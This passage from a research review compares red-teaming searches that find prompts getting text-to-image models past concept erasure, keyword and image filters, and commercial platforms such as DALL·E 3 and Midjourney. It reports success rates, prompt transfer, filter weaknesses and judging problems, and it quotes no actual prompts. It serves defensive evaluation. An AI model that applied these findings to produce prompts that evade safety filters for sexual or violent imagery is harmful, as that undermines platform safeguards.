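They began with 200 I2P prompts for which AdvUnlearn's nudity model had produced only safe images, so replaying those prompts should have yielded almost no successes. They drew three images for each altered prompt and rejected any prompt that contained a word from a blocklist. That is the test behind AutoPrompt's 30.5 percent success rate and P4D's 9.5. Ring-A-Bell managed only 0.5 percent. (The paper defines success as none of the three images being flagged as unsafe, but this must be a slip, since the rest of it treats unsafe images as the goal.)

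The blocklist explains some of these differences. Across four defended models, it rejected 97 percent of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts on average, so that search's low score provides almost no information about AdvUnlearn. It rejected 11 percent of P4D's prompts but only 1.5 percent of AutoPrompt's.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding the same ordinary phrase to every prompt, without any search. This succeeded 19.5 percent of the time, twice as often as P4D, so AdvUnlearn's encoder evidently fails on some plain language that can be found without a clever search. However, they measured success with NudeNet, which often flags pictures that aren't explicit, so both 19.5 and 30.5 percent are probably too high.

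AutoPrompt didn't beat P4D in every test. On Receler, a concept-erasure method that trains extra parts inside the denoising network, P4D did better on both nudity and violence. On AdvUnlearn, AutoPrompt led on violence by only about five prompts, with 66.0 percent to P4D's 60.8 percent.

#### Replaying prompts from another model

Liu and colleagues then tried the nudity prompts that had worked on one defended model against the others. SLD-MAX is the strongest setting of SLD, which steers generation away from unsafe concepts.

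| Replayed on | Prompts that worked on ESD | On SLD-MAX | On Receler | On AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 44.0% | 45.2% | 63.9% |
| SLD-MAX | 59.4% | – | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Receler | 41.5% | 39.7% | – | 70.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.8% | 11.3% | 11.0% | – |

This is an unusually clear case of a stored-prompt test overstating how well a defence works. Only 9.8 percent of the prompts that had worked on ESD also worked on AdvUnlearn, so AdvUnlearn stopped about nine in ten of them. But when AutoPrompt searched for new prompts against each model, it succeeded 61.5 percent of the time on ESD and 30.5 percent on AdvUnlearn, a reduction of only about half.

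Prompts transferred much better in the other direction. Of those that worked on AdvUnlearn, between 64 and 77 percent also worked on each of the other three models, well above the 40 percent that Liu and colleagues mention in their text. A developer who can run only one search should therefore probably run it against the most resistant model and reuse the resulting prompts on the others. But judging from the percentages, only about 61 prompts worked on AdvUnlearn, so the collection would be small.

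### Filters, alone and in combination

Li and colleagues also put filters around the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran DREAM against the whole system. In two further tests, they combined several defences. The table again covers sexual content and gives the percentage of successful prompts.

| Defence | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | FLIRT | JailFuzzer | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 72.4 | 92.2 |
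| Built-in image checker | 23.4 | 40.5 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Another image classifier | 26.3 | 4.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 57.3 |
| Text classifier | 37.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 42.0 | 62.3 |
| Keyword list and gibberish detector | 26.5 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 67.4 |
| Text and image classifiers together | not reported | 0.1 | 7.6 | not reported | 52.8 |
| Keyword list, ESD and built-in checker | not reported | 14.4 | 2.3 | not reported | 37.3 |

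JailFuzzer and DREAM show that the text classifier left much of the problem unsolved, although testing it only with MMA-Diffusion and FLIRT would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

P4D is missing from this table because its results with filters are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe it as adapting to each system, but its prompts have exactly the same similarity score with all four single filters as with no filter. The prompts were probably found on the unprotected generator and then reused. If so, its 0.0 percent against the keyword and gibberish filter would be a result for stored prompts rather than for a new search.

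The two image filters barely reduced the success rate of violent prompts. DREAM succeeded with 87.0 percent of its prompts without a filter, 86.4 percent with the built-in checker and 83.7 percent with the other image classifier. I2P's low rate hardly changed either, so the problem isn't specific to DREAM. The filters presumably detect mainly sexual images. The text classifier cut DREAM's rate to 42.5 percent, but JailFuzzer reached 46.4 percent.

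Combining defences helped, though the text and image classifiers did less together than their separate results would predict. If each had removed the same share of successes as it did alone, about 39 percent of DREAM's prompts would have succeeded against the pair. Instead, 52.8 percent did. The comparison is rough because DREAM trained separately for each system, but it suggests that a search can learn to get past both filters at once. The combination with ESD had the lowest success rate, 37.3 percent. Li and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests either combination would block, so we can't tell how much the extra protection interferes with ordinary use.

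Keeping a blocklist secret doesn't seem to add much protection. In a test with a keyword filter and UCE, a version of DREAM that knew the blocked words reached a final success rate of 63.4 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for a version that didn't. The version that knew the words did train faster, needing about 150 steps instead of 280.

GuardT2I also did worse against readable prompts, as expected, since it looks for a mismatch between wording and meaning. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) reports a success rate of 32.5 percent for its own search, which needs no access to the target's internals. FLIRT reached 25.7 percent, and none of the searches over tokens or embeddings exceeded 13.4 percent.

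### Commercial platforms

To test four commercial platforms, Li and colleagues trained DREAM and FLIRT on Stable Diffusion with image and text filters, then submitted 50 randomly chosen prompts to the platforms. Three of the researchers judged the images by majority vote, and the results were averaged across sexual content and violence.

| Platform | DREAM prompts that returned an image | Unsafe, DREAM | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | Unsafe, FLIRT |
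|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 96.1% | 57.9% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| DeepAI | 79.0% | 55.7% | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| Midjourney | 60.3% | 35.7% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 47.9% | 32.3% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

A prompt that passes the filters does not always produce a prohibited picture. On DALL·E 3, 28.3 percent of FLIRT's prompts returned an image, but only about one in ten of those prompts produced an unsafe one. Among DREAM's prompts that returned an image, about two in three produced an unsafe one.

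These tests used stored prompts, and nobody searched against the platforms themselves. A search that could adapt would probably do better, but it would also be easier to notice. A full DREAM run would need roughly 20,000 images, since it has about 300 steps and each compares at least two batches of 32. A company can watch for an account that sends thousands of requests and has many of them blocked, but it can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download.

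Prompts found on an old open model worked on all four services. This result matters more than the exact percentages, because the sample is small and the platforms have changed since 2025.

### How the judge changes the result

Most of the success rates so far come from automatic classifiers. Ma, Han and colleagues used several automatic judges and a panel of people in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), and got very different results.

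Their search, ADVPIE, has one model rewrite a harmless prompt repeatedly, guided by another model's assessment of the text and images. One target was Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is the AlignGuard model under another name. (Two of the researchers had also worked on AlignGuard.) These are the success rates on that model:

| Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 30.45% |
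| LLaVA Guard, a safety classifier | 24.73% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.11% |
| At least one of three people | 34.0% |
| At least two of three people | 11.5% |
| All three people | 1.5% |

The automatic figures are consistent with 6,600 prompts (30 starting prompts in each of 11 categories, times 20 rounds of rewriting). On that basis, Gemma would have counted about 2,010 successes and SafeSearch about seven. Ma and colleagues explain that SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content and flags images conservatively, so it isn't suited to all 11 categories. Gemma may count too many successes because it also guided ADVPIE's search, which may have learned to find images that Gemma flags, whether or not they are harmful.

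People counted about a third as many successes as Gemma, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because they used different criteria. For the automatic judges, a prompt had to pass OpenAI's moderation tool and produce at least one unsafe image out of three. The human judges decided for themselves whether a prompt looked harmless, which is probably a stricter requirement, since some of ADVPIE's published prompts openly describe blood and gore.

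The number of images per prompt also affects the success rate. People rated pairs of a prompt and an image, so each prompt apparently had only one chance to succeed. If 11.5 percent of single images were successes and the images were independent, about 31 percent of prompts would succeed with three images, which is almost exactly Gemma's figure. Images from the same prompt aren't independent, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the number of images could still account for much of the gap.

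The samples differed too. Ma and colleagues say that people rated 220 pairs for each method on each model, although the percentages for this model are consistent with 200. In describing the study, they don't say how they chose the pairs.

The human raters also agreed little with one another, even though they had discussed examples beforehand. If there were 200 pairs, each rater called about 16 percent of them successful on average. Three people marking pairs at random at that rate would produce at least one vote for 40 percent of the pairs and at least two for 7 percent. The actual figures were 34.0 and 11.5 percent, which is only slightly better than chance agreement. The 11.5 percent is therefore not a reliable correction to Gemma's 30.45.

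The choice of judge even changes which search looks strongest. With Gemma as the judge, FLIRT scored 33.3 percent, ahead of ADVPIE. By majority vote among people, ADVPIE came first and FLIRT scored 6.0 percent, though with 200 pairs, ADVPIE's lead over FLIRT could just about be chance.

The choice of judge also changes how useful the hardening looks. With Gemma as the judge, ADVPIE succeeded about half as often on the AlignGuard model (30.5 percent) as on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (57.8 percent), which has no such hardening. When success was decided by a majority of people, the rates were 11.5 percent on AlignGuard and 12.0 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. These are different generators, so neither comparison measures the effect of AlignGuard's training. Measuring that would require testing the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Ma and colleagues didn't include.

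The results show that new searches can still find weaknesses in AlignGuard, but not how many there are. The number found also depends on how long the search runs. On the Stable Diffusion 2.1 version of AlignGuard, ADVPIE's success rate kept rising for about 250 rounds, but the main tests stopped after 20.

### Retraining on the new prompts

Developers can also use the prompts found by each new search as training data. Some evidence suggests this helps, since training on DREAM's prompts sharply reduced DREAM's own success rate. Different concept-erased models also share many weaknesses, so a developer may not have to start from nothing with each model.

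The newer searches also produce prompts quickly enough for regular retraining. AutoPrompt took 13.5 hours to train on average and then generated its test prompts in 41 seconds, while P4D took 76.5 hours for the same test. Li and colleagues recommend replaying stored prompts as a first check, which takes little compute, and following up with an adaptive search when more thorough testing is needed.

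But attackers benefit from the same speed. Fifty extra training steps nearly doubled DREAM's success rate against the retrained model, and at its usual pace those steps take about two hours. A company that hosts its generator can respond by updating it, though some users may already have found the prompts. A developer who has published the weights can release a better version, but can't make anyone replace the old one.

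The reply therefore depends on what happens when the cycle repeats. Only one published experiment appears to have tested this with complete prompts and a generator retrained each time. In it, Li and colleagues alternated between DREAM and preference training for about six rounds.

The paper reports results only for the final model, so we don't know whether the sixth round still helped, or whether the small loss in CLIP score came early or would have grown with each further round. No one has tested that model with AutoPrompt or ADVPIE, which both write readable prompts in a different way from DREAM.

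AdvUnlearn had been through 1,000 rounds of searching and updating, and AutoPrompt still got past it. More rounds of the same search may only make a model better at resisting that search.
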